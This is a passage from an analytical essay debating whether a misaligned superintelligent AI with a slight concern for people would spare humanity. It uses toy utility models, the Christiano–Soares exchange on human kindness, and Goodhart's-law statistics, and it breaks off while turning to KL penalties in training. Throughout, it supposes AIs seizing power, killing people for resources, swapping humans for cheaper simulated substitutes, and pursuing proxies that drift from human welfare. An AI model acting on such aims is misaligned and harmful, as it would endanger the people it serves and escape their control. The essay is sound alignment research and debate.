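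Averaging provably can never make some subagents better off without making another worse off. With two subagents and two possible outcomes, the product can't either. With three or more outcomes, it sometimes can. Suppose two subagents each put 90 per cent on the same compromise, 8 per cent on their own favourite outcome and 2 per cent on the other's favourite. The product with equal weights puts about 92 per cent on the compromise and 4 per cent on each favourite. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, while under averaging it would fall to −0.417.

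If the only choice is between a world with people and a world without them, one drive has to lose from the merger. If people could instead keep one planet while the AI takes everything else, the merger might benefit both drives. But Lee and colleagues also show that for some sets of subagents, no choice of weights benefits every member. Their theory describes a network's output at a single step, with a utility function taken from its training objective. It shows that a mutually beneficial merger is possible, not that training would produce one or that the merger would include a small concern for people.

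### Christiano's measure of kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist, and he informally describes several ways to measure it. One is the fraction of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. Another is how much weight the agent gives to that preference relative to its others. A third treats the agent as an economy of subagents and measures what fraction of them are kind, or were kind before they struck a bargain.

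The share of the AI's preferences that are kind equals the share of its resources that it spends on people if the subagents bargain in proportion to their numbers, or if returns are logarithmic. Otherwise the two shares can be very different. In the linear model, 40 per cent of the AI's preferences could be kind while it spent nothing on people. With square-root returns, if a millionth of its preferences were kind, it would spend a quarter of a trillionth of its resources on people.

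This affects one of his main arguments, that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind. That claim is about the number of preferences. To conclude that the AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on humans, we also need a reason to think that the share of resources it spends on kindness would be about the same as the share of its preferences that are kind. If we define kindness as spending instead, it follows much more easily that people survive. Soares accepts that an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way would have a decent chance of giving them an enjoyable future. But then most of the argument has to be about whether an AI would have any kindness in this sense.

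However, Christiano's argument doesn't strictly need proportional shares. His reply to Soares in *But why would the AI kill us?* relies only on the claim that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that a faint preference for doing so would outweigh the loss. A satiable concern for humans, meaning one that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy, is enough for that.

### When a limited amount is enough

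Suppose the concern is that the people now alive keep living and fare well. Meeting it costs a fraction c of the AI's resources and adds b to its score. Spending less achieves nothing, and spending more adds nothing. The main aim is linear, so the AI compares two scores:

- without humans: 1
- with humans: 1 − c + b

The AI spares humans exactly when b is greater than c. If c is a billionth of the AI's resources and b is a millionth, b is a thousand times c, so the AI spares them and keeps 99.9999999 per cent of its resources for everything else. If b is only a trillionth, it is a thousand times too small and people die. The AI might still keep them as uploads, which Greenblatt thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources, but it would then be roughly indifferent because b and c would be about equal.

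A satiable concern can be fully met with a fixed amount of resources, whereas the square-root concern competes for every additional unit. The satiable concern's weight can be a thousand times its share of resources, as it is here when b is a millionth, and the concern is still fully met.

If the main aim gets 99 per cent of its value from a sliver of resources, as in Carlsmith's example, giving up a billionth of the remaining resources lowers the score by only 10⁻¹¹, so b could be a hundred times smaller and still keep people alive. If the main aim is satiable too and the AI has resources left over, it could spare people without giving up anything else it cares about.

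Both b and c are fractions of what the main aim would be worth with all the AI's resources. A small fraction can still be a large amount, which leads to a difficulty that the commenter with the peaches raised. Suppose that to preserve Earth, the AI must give up one of the billion galaxies it could reach. That is only a billionth of the total, but a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, and it is unclear why an AI with only a slight concern for humans would give up so much.

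Whether a small concern for humans keeps them alive depends on whether the concern grows with the AI's wealth. An AI might be willing to give up at most ten stars to save humanity, however many it owned. It would leave Earth its sunlight, which is a tiny part of one star's output, but it would not wait a month before expanding. On the earlier rough estimate, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion of everything it could own, or about 800 million stars. So its refusal to wait could kill people even though it would have left them their sunlight.

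Greenblatt replied that he had a different kind of caring in mind, in which an AI would spend a billionth to a trillionth of its resources on humans even after learning that it was extremely rich. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the ultimate arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive. But he noted that people often have other motives, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another commenter found this implausible for a superintelligence. They thought it looked like scope insensitivity, the human tendency to respond to large and small quantities in much the same way, and that an AI that generalised it would lose many of its other abilities.

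I don't think the commenter is right that such caring has to be a defect. Suppose the main aim has logarithmic returns and the AI owns R units of resources. Giving up a small fraction c takes its value from ln R to ln R + ln(1 − c), a loss of about c whatever R is. If satisfying its concern for humans were worth a millionth on that scale, the AI would give up a billionth of its resources to do so, whether it owned a planet or the reachable universe. Greenblatt says he isn't assuming diminishing returns, but they are the simplest way to get the behaviour he describes. If the main aim has linear returns, he needs some other reason for the concern to grow with the AI's resources, such as a motive that applies to what the AI does to existing people and not to how much matter it ends up with.

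### When something cheaper will do

All these versions assume that only living humans can satisfy the human aim. Suppose instead that something else satisfies it equally well, such as simple simulations that report being happy, and that they cost s, which is less than c. The scores are now:

- neither: 1
- humans: 1 − c + b
- substitutes: 1 − s + b

Substitutes beat humans by c − s, whatever the value of b. If c, for humans, is a billionth and s, for substitutes, is a trillionth, the AI chooses substitutes whether b is a millionth or one half. A stronger concern only increases its preference for having either humans or substitutes over having neither. In the thread under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares similarly says that the AI would have to like humans more than the "puppets" it could build from them.

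If substitutes are only nearly as good as real people, the weight matters again. If they are worth qb, where q is below 1, the AI keeps humans when (1 − q)b is greater than c − s. With b at a millionth and the same c and s, the AI keeps people when substitutes are 99 per cent as good, but replaces them when substitutes are 99.99 per cent as good. A small concern therefore protects people only if the AI values substitutes noticeably less. Raising b to a hundred-thousandth or more would save people even when substitutes are 99.99 per cent as good.

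Raising b has the opposite effect if q is above 1, so that the AI's learned aim rates the substitutes more highly than humans. The AI would then pay extra to replace people, and the more it cared, the more it would pay. (Why a learned aim might prefer something other than living people is a question about how the AI acquires and revises its concepts, which the model leaves out.)

### What coherence leaves open

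The versions of the model give mixed support to the two-outcome claim, on which a learned aim ends up either strongly satisfied or exposed as a mere proxy:

| The human aim | What humans get if its weight is a millionth and Earth costs a billionth | Bearing on the two-outcome claim |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | nothing | supports the lack of a middle ground, but the aim loses through low weight and not through being a proxy |
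| Logarithmic, or a bargain in proportion to weight | a millionth, which is plenty | contradicts it, since a partial concern survives |
| Square root | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, too little for a habitable Earth | contradicts it in form, though people may die anyway |
| Satiable | Earth, at a cost of a billionth | agrees that the aim can be fully satisfied, but a tiny weight is enough |
| Met more cheaply by a substitute | nothing, at any weight | supports it, since the aim was never quite about people |

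The AI is perfectly coherent and has the same resources in every row, so neither coherence nor power explains why people survive in only some rows.

The last row is the pessimists' best case, because it doesn't depend on the concern being weak. The linear case supports them less than it seems to. Its outcome is all or nothing, but the threshold doesn't depend on whether the AI has understood human welfare correctly. Even a concern that captured human welfare perfectly would get nothing if its weight were 49 per cent. Anyone who argues from this case that people will die has to defend linearity, and Carlsmith is right that coherence arguments don't establish it.

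But we also shouldn't treat the satiable case as the normal one. An AI's small, satiable concern can be about the wrong thing. An AI that wanted one well-kept sample of human civilisation, for instance, could save a few thousand people and let the rest die.

### When a larger aim gets in the way

In the cases so far, the main aim has conflicted with the concern for humans only because both use resources. The conflict could be more direct if the AI gained from doing something to people that they would hate. One commenter objected to Christiano that humans may well spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but spend far more on eating meat, cheese and eggs. Spending on animal protection alone is therefore a very misleading measure of how hens fare.

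We can add this to the satiable case by letting g be what the main aim gains from harming people, beyond the resources that sparing them would use. The AI leaves them unharmed only if b is greater than c + g. If b is a millionth and c is a billionth, b is a thousand times c, so people are safe when g is zero. If g is a hundred-thousandth, they die, even though the AI's concern for them is as strong as before. The AI might still use some resources to make their deaths painless.

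How worrying this is depends on where g would come from. People keep hens because they want eggs and don't yet have a substitute that most of them like as much and can buy as cheaply. If people become useless to a superintelligence, as Soares expects, it will have no such motive to farm them. In this respect the comparison with animals may be too pessimistic. The comparison fits better while the AI is still taking power, because killing people could then help it succeed. Greenblatt thinks that extremely small motives to keep people alive are unlikely to prevent many deaths of this kind, or deaths caused by an AI that actively wants to harm people, though much larger motives might.

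Small aims can also conflict with each other. The commenter who mentioned peaches asked why an AI that acts on minor motives would act on the one we happen to like. It might also slightly want to save Earth's ecosystem, cure cancer or make the planet beautiful, and people might not survive what it did to achieve that.

If the aims are satiable, the AI may not have to choose between them. Suppose that it values living people at a millionth and an Earth without people at two millionths, and that each takes a billionth of its resources. It could use one billionth to leave Earth empty and another to house everyone elsewhere, where they would survive even if they disliked being moved. Its score would then be 1 − (2 × 10⁻⁹) + (3 × 10⁻⁶), which is higher than if it satisfied only one of the aims. Greenblatt gives roughly this answer, that keeping people alive takes few resources even if the AI does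 something else with Earth.

This doesn't work when the other aim is about the people themselves. The commenter's list also included making the world as law-abiding as possible and creating plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. An AI that wanted the same people both to live as they choose and to be perfectly law-abiding couldn't satisfy both wishes by using another planet. It would have to compromise or follow the stronger wish. Greenblatt thinks active motives to harm people are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the humans who are currently alive. But a concern for those humans' welfare is just as specific, so the same argument would apply to it.

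## Humans and weaker creatures: is slight kindness common among minds?

If an AI's concern for the people now alive is satiable, a weight of a millionth could be enough to save them. It is harder to say how likely an AI is to have any such concern, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Humans are the closest example we have of powerful minds among weaker ones, so both sides look at how people treat cows, fish and endangered species. In 2023, Christiano and Soares debated this evidence at length in the comments under another of Soares's essays.

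### Christiano's case

Christiano began with the example of cows, arguing that people care slightly about whether actual cows get what the cows want, and don't just have tastes that a better-designed cow-shaped object could satisfy. In his view, people kill cows only when this helps them achieve something else that matters to them. He thought it safe to say that humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist. A millionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 million a year, and a few large animal charities together already spend more than that.

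Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent confident that an AI would have less than a trillionth of this "kindness". He found it striking that they were so sure AIs would be a million times less kind than the one intelligent species we know. He meant only enough concern for the weak to make a trivial effort on their behalf, and he set aside AIs that want something incompatible with human survival.

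One of his reasons is that messy preferences give kindness more chances to appear. If a mind has N independent preferences and each has a probability q of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

With a thousand preferences and a q of one in a thousand, this is 63 per cent. If q is one in a million, it is only 0.1 per cent. Messiness therefore helps a lot only if the number of independent preferences is close to or above 1/q, and nobody knows either number for an AI.

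The same reasoning applies to nasty preferences. One participant asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its preferences to protecting the weak wouldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer. Christiano replied that selection favours spite far less in AIs than it did in humans, because it is hard to see what an AI would gain from spite during training. The participant thought spite might still arise if developers trained AIs against each other or tried to teach them a sense of justice.

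Christiano also argued that selection hardly acts against tiny amounts of kindness, because an agent that gives away a trillionth of its resources is at almost no disadvantage. This doesn't show that kindness will appear, since selection for it could be just as weak. He concluded that whether it appears depends on the quirks of particular minds and learning methods, and that neither side can settle the question by appealing to selection.

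Finally, AI training seems to push towards kindness. Being kind to people is a very good strategy for an AI in training. The AI also learns to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and its developers expect it to appear kind. Humans evolved to be kind without any deliberate effort to make them so. Christiano therefore thinks an AI could have some kindness even if we can't solve alignment.

### What one kind species can tell us

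Any species that builds a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI would kill it, whether or not the species itself is kind. So people didn't choose this question because of how humans turned out. This is a reply to the objection that every species might notice some trait of its own and conclude that most minds share it. That would be the Texas sharpshooter's fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Christiano agrees that this reasoning would be a mistake about art, since we ask whether AIs will like art only because humans do.

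If he is right, we can learn quite a lot from a single observation. Suppose we start with no idea what fraction of minds are slightly kind, and treat every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If we then meet one randomly chosen mind and find it slightly kind, the chance that the next one is too is two thirds, and the chance that fewer than a tenth of all minds are slightly kind is 1 per cent.

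Observing one kind mind may change even a strong initial opinion that kindness is rare. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that only one mind in a million is kind, and give the remaining 1 per cent to the view that half are. After meeting one kind mind, this person should favour the second view by about 5,000 to 1.

This is roughly why Christiano isn't persuaded by the claim that kindness should be rare a priori. He regards it as a poorly grounded guess about which minds are common, and thinks our one observation, humans, is better evidence. He gives much the same answer to people who think kindness is as arbitrary as a wish to fill the universe with squiggles. If kindness were that rare, finding it in the only intelligent species anyone has examined would be a remarkable coincidence.

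However, these calculations assume that humans and AIs come from the same population of minds. In Soares's paraphrase, Christiano argues that we might start with a 50 per cent chance that another mind is kind in the human way, and lower it to 10 per cent because human development was peculiar, but that we shouldn't go as low as 0.1 per cent. To justify 0.1 per cent, a sceptic would have to show that AI training lacks whatever made humans kind.

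Some sceptics say that human kindness is an instinct that evolved for relatives or babies and spread to strangers and animals by accident. Others attribute it to the difficulty of compressing the design of a brain into a genome. Christiano replies to both that AI training has its own accidents and imperfections, and nobody has shown that these are less likely to lead to kindness. He adds that people can tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak and still care a little about all of them, so kindness to strangers can't simply be a failure to notice that they are strangers.

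### A long list of accidents

Yudkowsky has attributed human kindness to many accidents, about ten by Christiano's count. In his account, humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. They usually lived among allies, used empathy to understand each other, and happened to acquire religion and a belief in objective morality. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky concluded that perhaps 5 per cent of alien species and almost no AIs would be kind.

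Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of their book's online supplement. Their first example is that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. They guess that our ancestors had to predict each other's behaviour, and that the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. The brain doesn't fully separate the pain it imagines from its own, so we feel some of it. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain from the outside and could predict it without feeling anything.

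Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine aliens who were better at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such aliens might have evolved to track exactly who shared half their genes and who shared an eighth, and never developed a goodwill that could extend to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters too. They think the belief that God made all people equal helped to end slavery, and they aren't sure humans would have arrived at universal kindness without it.

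Soares had made a similar case in 2022, in answer to people who hoped that an AI trained among other agents would come to care about them. These people could point out that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, and that humans are fairly good at spotting partners who don't really care about them. Soares replied that kindness is only one way to be a good ally. A reputation for honesty might do the same work, as might a mind that others can easily read. Even a mind that does adopt some of its partners' aims has to settle how far to adopt them, how long to be patient and how to deal with cheats. If it settles these differently from humans, people may not recognise the result as kindness. (He also expected reflection to destroy much of whatever kindness an AI began with.)

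One commenter replied that this history matters only through the minds it produced. To copy human kindness, developers would need to reproduce the relevant workings of the brain, but not the tribes or the shortage of calories that led to them. They may not even need to copy those workings closely. Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, yet people can rely on them well enough outside the conditions of their training. He thinks AIs with alien motives might be similar, but considers it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seizing power.

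Christiano mainly objected that the list supports the opposite conclusion. If ten separate things each made humans kinder, other minds will probably have some things that make them kinder too. Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose another mind has a one-half chance of having each of the ten causes, independently of the others. Kindness would then appear in one mind in 1,024 if it requires all ten causes, but in 1,023 in 1,024 if any one of them is enough.

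Christiano thinks the causes of kindness roughly add up. If so, the more causes there are, the less kindness varies across minds relative to the average. The standard deviation is as large as the average with one cause and about a third of the average with ten.

But the causes might multiply instead. Suppose each of the ten either raises the share of resources that a mind spends on weak creatures tenfold or cuts it to a tenth. Humans spend a millionth, and a weak species needs a billionth to survive. The result now depends on how lucky humans were:

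| How the ten causes combine | How many favoured humans | Chance that another mind is kind enough |
|---|---|---:|
| All ten are necessary | all ten | 0.1 per cent |
| Any one is enough | at least one | 99.9 per cent |
| They multiply | five | 83 per cent |
| They multiply | all ten | 1 per cent |

To defend the pessimistic figures, Yudkowsky would have to show either that kindness needs nearly everything on his list or that humans were exceptionally lucky. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky gives no argument that the human versions of these factors are unusually favourable to kindness. Yudkowsky was explaining why a kind species is kind, so the factors he listed were bound to look favourable.

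Yudkowsky's position is stronger for AIs than for aliens. The calculation treats the causes of kindness as independent, but an AI that never evolved in a group of similar creatures lacks many of them at once, however long the list is. Whether it is kind then depends on its training. Christiano persuaded at least one reader of the exchange that the chance of evolved aliens being kind was somewhat higher than 5 per cent. That reader still thought it about 90 per cent likely that the AIs humans build will have no kindness at all, because an AI can understand kindness without valuing it.

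### Ice cream and selective breeding

Even if developers reward an AI for kindness, it might learn to want something else. Yudkowsky illustrates this with ice cream. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sugar, fat and salt because it led them to nourishing food. Their descendants invented ice cream, which satisfies that taste better than anything our ancestors ate. Sexual desire also reliably led to children until people invented contraception. An observer who knew only that evolution favoured having descendants would have struggled to predict ice cream or contraception. An AI that learned to please people might similarly end up wanting something that has little to do with their welfare.

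In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope replies, much as Carlsmith does, that AIs encounter human values during training, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Pope also compares AI training only to learning within a person's lifetime, not to evolution. On this view, people like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding, and developers can keep an AI from acquiring unwanted preferences in the same way by not rewarding behaviour they don't want. But developers can do this only for behaviour they recognise, and an AI pursuing a proxy can earn the same rewards as one pursuing the intended aim.

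Christiano thought Yudkowsky was applying the analogy selectively. Yudkowsky expects an AI's training for kindness to end in something like ice cream, but he also explains how evolution, with much weaker pressure towards kindness, left humans with a kindness that extends far beyond the conditions in which it evolved. Caring about a fish, like loving ice cream, is a departure from genetic fitness. The analogy shows that learned aims can drift far from what training selected for, but not in which direction. Human motives drifted from fitness towards kindness, while an AI trained to be kind would start near kindness and could drift away from it.

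Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that if people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the results would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully managed the breeding, he thinks it might keep working well beyond current human abilities. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained of finding no answer to this argument there. But behaviour can also mislead breeders who select on it, and Christiano expects the method to fail eventually.

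The argument against expecting AIs to be kind that Christiano found most compelling is that evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep optimising an AI as it gets smarter. On this argument, humans would eventually have stopped being so kind if evolution had kept optimising them as they grew cleverer. Christiano granted that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a significant liability. But he thinks the argument doesn't really work unless kindness puts AIs at a disadvantage in the training they actually get. An AI that learns to write software may seldom have to choose between its score and someone's welfare, while one that learns to win wars would face that choice constantly.

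### Kindness that stops at the in-group

Christiano may also have overestimated how kind people are. One LessWrong commenter noted that humans include both St Francis, who preached to animals, and regimes that committed genocide while millions of ordinary people went along. The commenter argued that kindness depends heavily on whom people count as their own group, and can be zero for everyone else. An AI that inherited a little human kindness might therefore not extend it to humans in general.

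Christiano's figure of a millionth is for humanity as a whole, so it doesn't show these differences. Suppose one person in a thousand gives a thousandth of their resources to weak creatures and everyone else gives nothing. Humanity then gives a millionth, but a person picked at random to rule the world would give nothing 99.9 per cent of the time. A single AI that takes over might be more like that ruler than like humanity. But an AI that has learned from a vast number of people's writing might combine some of everyone's motives, in which case the collective figure would be the better guide.

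People who care about animals don't necessarily want them to exist. Another commenter would spend a large part of their resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't be bothered by a future with no chickens. An AI with this attitude might treat living people well and still be content for humanity to die out.

Conservation shows nearly the reverse, since people make some effort to save endangered species but do very little for what the individual animals want. One participant in the exchange found this hopeful, arguing that humans' wish not to die out is so simple and deep that an AI with any concern for their preferences should pick it up. But a small population is enough to save a species. Chimpanzees and gorillas survive in tiny numbers, partly because they didn't compete too directly with our ancestors, while *Homo erectus* competed with smarter hominids and went extinct. The way people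 treat endangered species is therefore better evidence that some humans would survive than that all eight billion would.

Humans learned to care well for each other partly because the people they cared for could object. One commenter argued that this took generations of complaints from people with enough power to press them, so a medieval person with superhuman powers would probably have made even their loved ones miserable. Animals never had that power, and humans might not have it over an AI. The commenter therefore expects that even an AI that cared about people would care about them the way people care about animals or cultures, not the way they care about friends.

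### What it means to satisfy someone's preferences

Soares objected that the word "kindness" had too many other associations, and called what Christiano was describing "pseudokindness". He thought it was so loosely defined that many versions would be no use to humans. For example, if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to granting the wishes of existing weak agents, perhaps only the most careful people could use their wishes without killing or ruining themselves. It is also unclear whether an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences should let the baby grow up.

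An AI that cared about human preferences could go by what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is roughly what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out which of these approaches people ought to prefer, but he considers it unlikely that an AI would happen to care in that particular way, because there are so many ways to care about preferences.

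He also denied that humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if he could instead spend it on satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to become wiser beings who understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of just granting its desires. As in the two-aim model, an agent may use no resources to give weak creatures what they want if it prefers a similar substitute. If Soares is right about this, humans don't have the trait whose frequency Christiano is trying to estimate.

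Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help someone and find that the person really dislikes it, they try something else. He conceded that some unreflective utilitarians might "help" humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this was unusual. Soares answered that he had a subtler failure in mind, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences might agree to every step of a process and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

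Christiano thought this set the standard too high. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that is waiting for humans to arrive, can communicate clearly, and has preferences about as coherent as ours. One member of the species hopes that humans, who gain nothing from murdering them, will let them get on with their lives. Another is sure that humans will have strong opinions about how the species' society should look and will transform it in a way that is about as bad as murder. Christiano found the first member's view far more plausible. Respecting people's preferences usually involves ideas such as autonomy and self-determination, and he didn't think humans would need to work out the species' extrapolated volition to avoid killing them all.

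The safest course for an unsure helper may be to do very little. One participant said that if they were worried about ruining an alien's life, they wouldn't give it any new power or wisdom. Another suggested that the simplest form of pseudokindness is strict non-intervention, in which the AI gives people some resources and leaves them alone. That would avoid the disasters caused by granting wishes, but it would also leave people free to destroy themselves.

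But helpers don't always stop when people object. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that Christians sent missionaries to convert foreign peoples, by force where persuasion failed, because they cared about saving them from hell. The missionaries could understand the objections, but overrode them because they thought they knew what was good for those people.

Objecting also becomes harder when the difference in ability is very large. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight asked whether humans could respect dogs' property rights, since it would be so hard to tell whether a dog had understood a deal or been cheated. The commenter thought an AI might have to give people a regular income so they could recover from being cheated.

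The dispute about precision is therefore mainly about how well people would live. Almost any reasonable way of respecting their preferences would rule out killing them, since few preferences are as clear or as widely shared as the wish to stay alive. The exceptions are an AI that grants wishes without safeguards and one that doesn't treat people's objections as a reason to stop. Yudkowsky has granted something close to Christiano's point about humans. In an interview with Lex Fridman, he asked Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by extremely slow aliens who kept something like factory farms. He accepted that Fridman, who is presumably nice, wouldn't just slaughter the aliens to get his way.

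### Where the participants ended up

Soares still thought that people would find it hard to help aliens well by magically granting their preferences, because giving someone power before wisdom can easily wreck them. He gave the example of teenagers who might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy if they could. But he said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them, because preferences about existing agents might be a common result of otherwise random drives. He thought this argument plausibly raised the chance of this to at least one in a thousand, and he wasn't sure where he would end up.

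He was also somewhat persuaded that saying everyone would die could mislead people if it left out that an AI might store their brain-states and run them later. He considered adding footnotes saying so. Christiano thought the distinction between being stored and staying alive was important for an AI with a trillionth of kindness, but that with a billionth, people might not have to die at all.

Yudkowsky took almost no part in the exchange. When his essay on sunlight appeared in 2024, a commenter urged him to answer Christiano and not only the weaker argument that the solar system is large. Another commenter defended him, saying that Soares had a proper model of what leads to good outcomes, while Christiano was mostly saying "I don't know", which nobody can argue with. That seems unfair to Christiano, because uncertainty can be the correct position when the evidence is weak. His opponents could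 still refute it by showing that their model explains human kindness better than rival models do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's later writing is closer to their original view than to Soares's concession. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that picks up a slight preference for almost every concept in its training text, including "free people getting what they want". They concede that humans are a bit like this, but they mostly guess that it is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past, and that an AI wouldn't share it. Elsewhere in the supplement, they doubt that evolution would reliably produce kindness a second time, even if it started again from primates.

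They are less confident about aliens than about AIs. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think kindness is much more likely to appear in an alien society than to arise spontaneously in an AI that has learned to predict human text and solve artificial problems. Christiano would see the human text as a reason for hope, since it gives an AI many kind people to imitate.

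## An imperfect measure pushed hard: when a learned aim stops tracking human welfare

An AI that learned kindness by imitating people would probably learn it imperfectly. According to the two-outcome claim, a superintelligence that pursued this imperfect aim to the extreme would leave people either thriving or gone. Simple statistical models can produce either result, depending largely on the kind of error in the aim.

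Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four kinds of Goodhart effect. The causal and adversarial kinds arise when someone interferes with the link between the measure and the goal, or games the measure. The regressional and extremal kinds require only that someone pick outcomes with high scores.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best, because selecting for height also favors people who are tall but unskilled. A coach who knows this can give height less weight and look at other things. An AI whose final aim is the proxy has no reason to do this, since it isn't using the proxy to measure something else.

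Extremal Goodhart occurs when conditions move outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how readings relate to damage would badly underestimate the damage from a hurricane. The AI that wants people to say they are pleased leaves that range once it can produce those statements without any people.

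### When a high score is mostly error

Let V be the human welfare in a possible outcome and E the error in the AI's aim. The AI scores the outcome at P = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. If the AI finds an outcome with a high score t, how much welfare should we expect it to contain?

If V and E are both normally distributed, they contribute equally on average, so the expected welfare is t/2. More generally, it is

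t × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Even if the error had 99 times the variance of welfare, an outcome with a score of t would give people an average welfare of t/100, which still grows with t. Optimising harder always helps them, though their welfare rises by less than the score. With equal variances, an AI that picked the best of a million random outcomes by the measure P would get an average welfare of about 3.4, compared with 4.9 if it picked by welfare V.

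This works because extreme values of a normal distribution are very rare. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a welfare of 5 and an error of 5 than from a welfare of 0 and an error of 10.

Now suppose the error has the same variance but a heavy tail, so that huge errors are still rare but far more likely than under a normal distribution. One example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of one. The chance of an error above 10 is then about one in 5,000, compared with about one in 10²³ under a normal distribution. The chance that welfare and error each contribute at least 5 is less than one in a billion, so a score of 10 almost certainly comes from one huge error and ordinary welfare.

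| Score P | Expected welfare with normal error | Expected welfare with heavy-tailed error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in general, if welfare V and error E are independent and E has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, expected welfare falls back to its average as the required score rises. If E has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, expected welfare grows without limit. A heavy tail on the error isn't enough by itself to make expected welfare fall back to its average, because if welfare had the same heavy-tailed distribution, the two would again contribute equally and expected welfare would be t/2.

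The heavy-tailed column shows the pessimistic outcome in the two-outcome claim, where the aim tracks welfare while the AI is weak and stops tracking it later. An observer who saw only scores up to 3 would have no warning, and might even prefer the heavy-tailed version. The normal column shows the optimistic outcome, where people do better the harder the AI pushes. But it also contradicts the claim that a slightly wrong aim gives people nothing, because people still benefit from half of this AI's score even though the other half is error at every level of power.

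### What the average outcome is like

When the measure's error is heavy-tailed, the AI's effort ends up doing nothing for people but leaves them no worse off than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this a weak Goodhart effect. In a strong Goodhart effect, further optimisation is harmful.

Even a weak effect could kill everyone, depending on which outcomes we average over. The average is ordinary life if we count only what an AI might do while behaving roughly as it did in training. But if we count every way a superintelligence could arrange the matter in the solar system, hardly any of the outcomes contain people.

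Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal and probably destroys what people care about. They define catastrophe as performance below a threshold between the two robots' levels. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI optimising a fixed objective about outcomes tends to fall below that threshold unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. If the AI's capability is suitably limited, the same objective can produce valuable outcomes.

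This fits the pattern in the heavy-tailed column, where moderate optimisation helps and extreme optimisation doesn't. But Marklund and colleagues assume, among other things, that optimising an arbitrary objective usually ends badly, and their threshold applies to the value of the whole outcome. A future with people on one planet and nothing else of value could be above or below that threshold. They also limit the argument to objectives about outcomes, so it doesn't cover motives about the AI's own actions, such as a refusal to kill.

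### Errors that depend on welfare

Light tails don't guarantee a good result if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues imagine an aim that is perfectly accurate about very good and very bad outcomes but makes large errors about mediocre ones. Welfare is normal with a variance of one. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of four, and otherwise there is no error. The aim isn't biased at any level of welfare. Even so, nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre outcomes, because a large error is much more common than exceptional welfare. Expected welfare approaches 1 and gets no further, however hard the AI pushes. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among mediocre outcomes, those with the most welfare are also the likeliest to reach a very high score.)

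So the two-outcome claim doesn't follow from the shape of the tails alone. We would also need to know where the AI's aim is most mistaken, and nobody can currently inspect an AI's aims well enough to find out.

### Why staying close to normal behaviour may not help

Developers try to limit these effects during training by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure how far it has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average, over the trained model's actions, of the logarithm of how many times more likely it is than the original to take each action. One might hope that a model with a low KL still behaves much like the original and is therefore about as safe.

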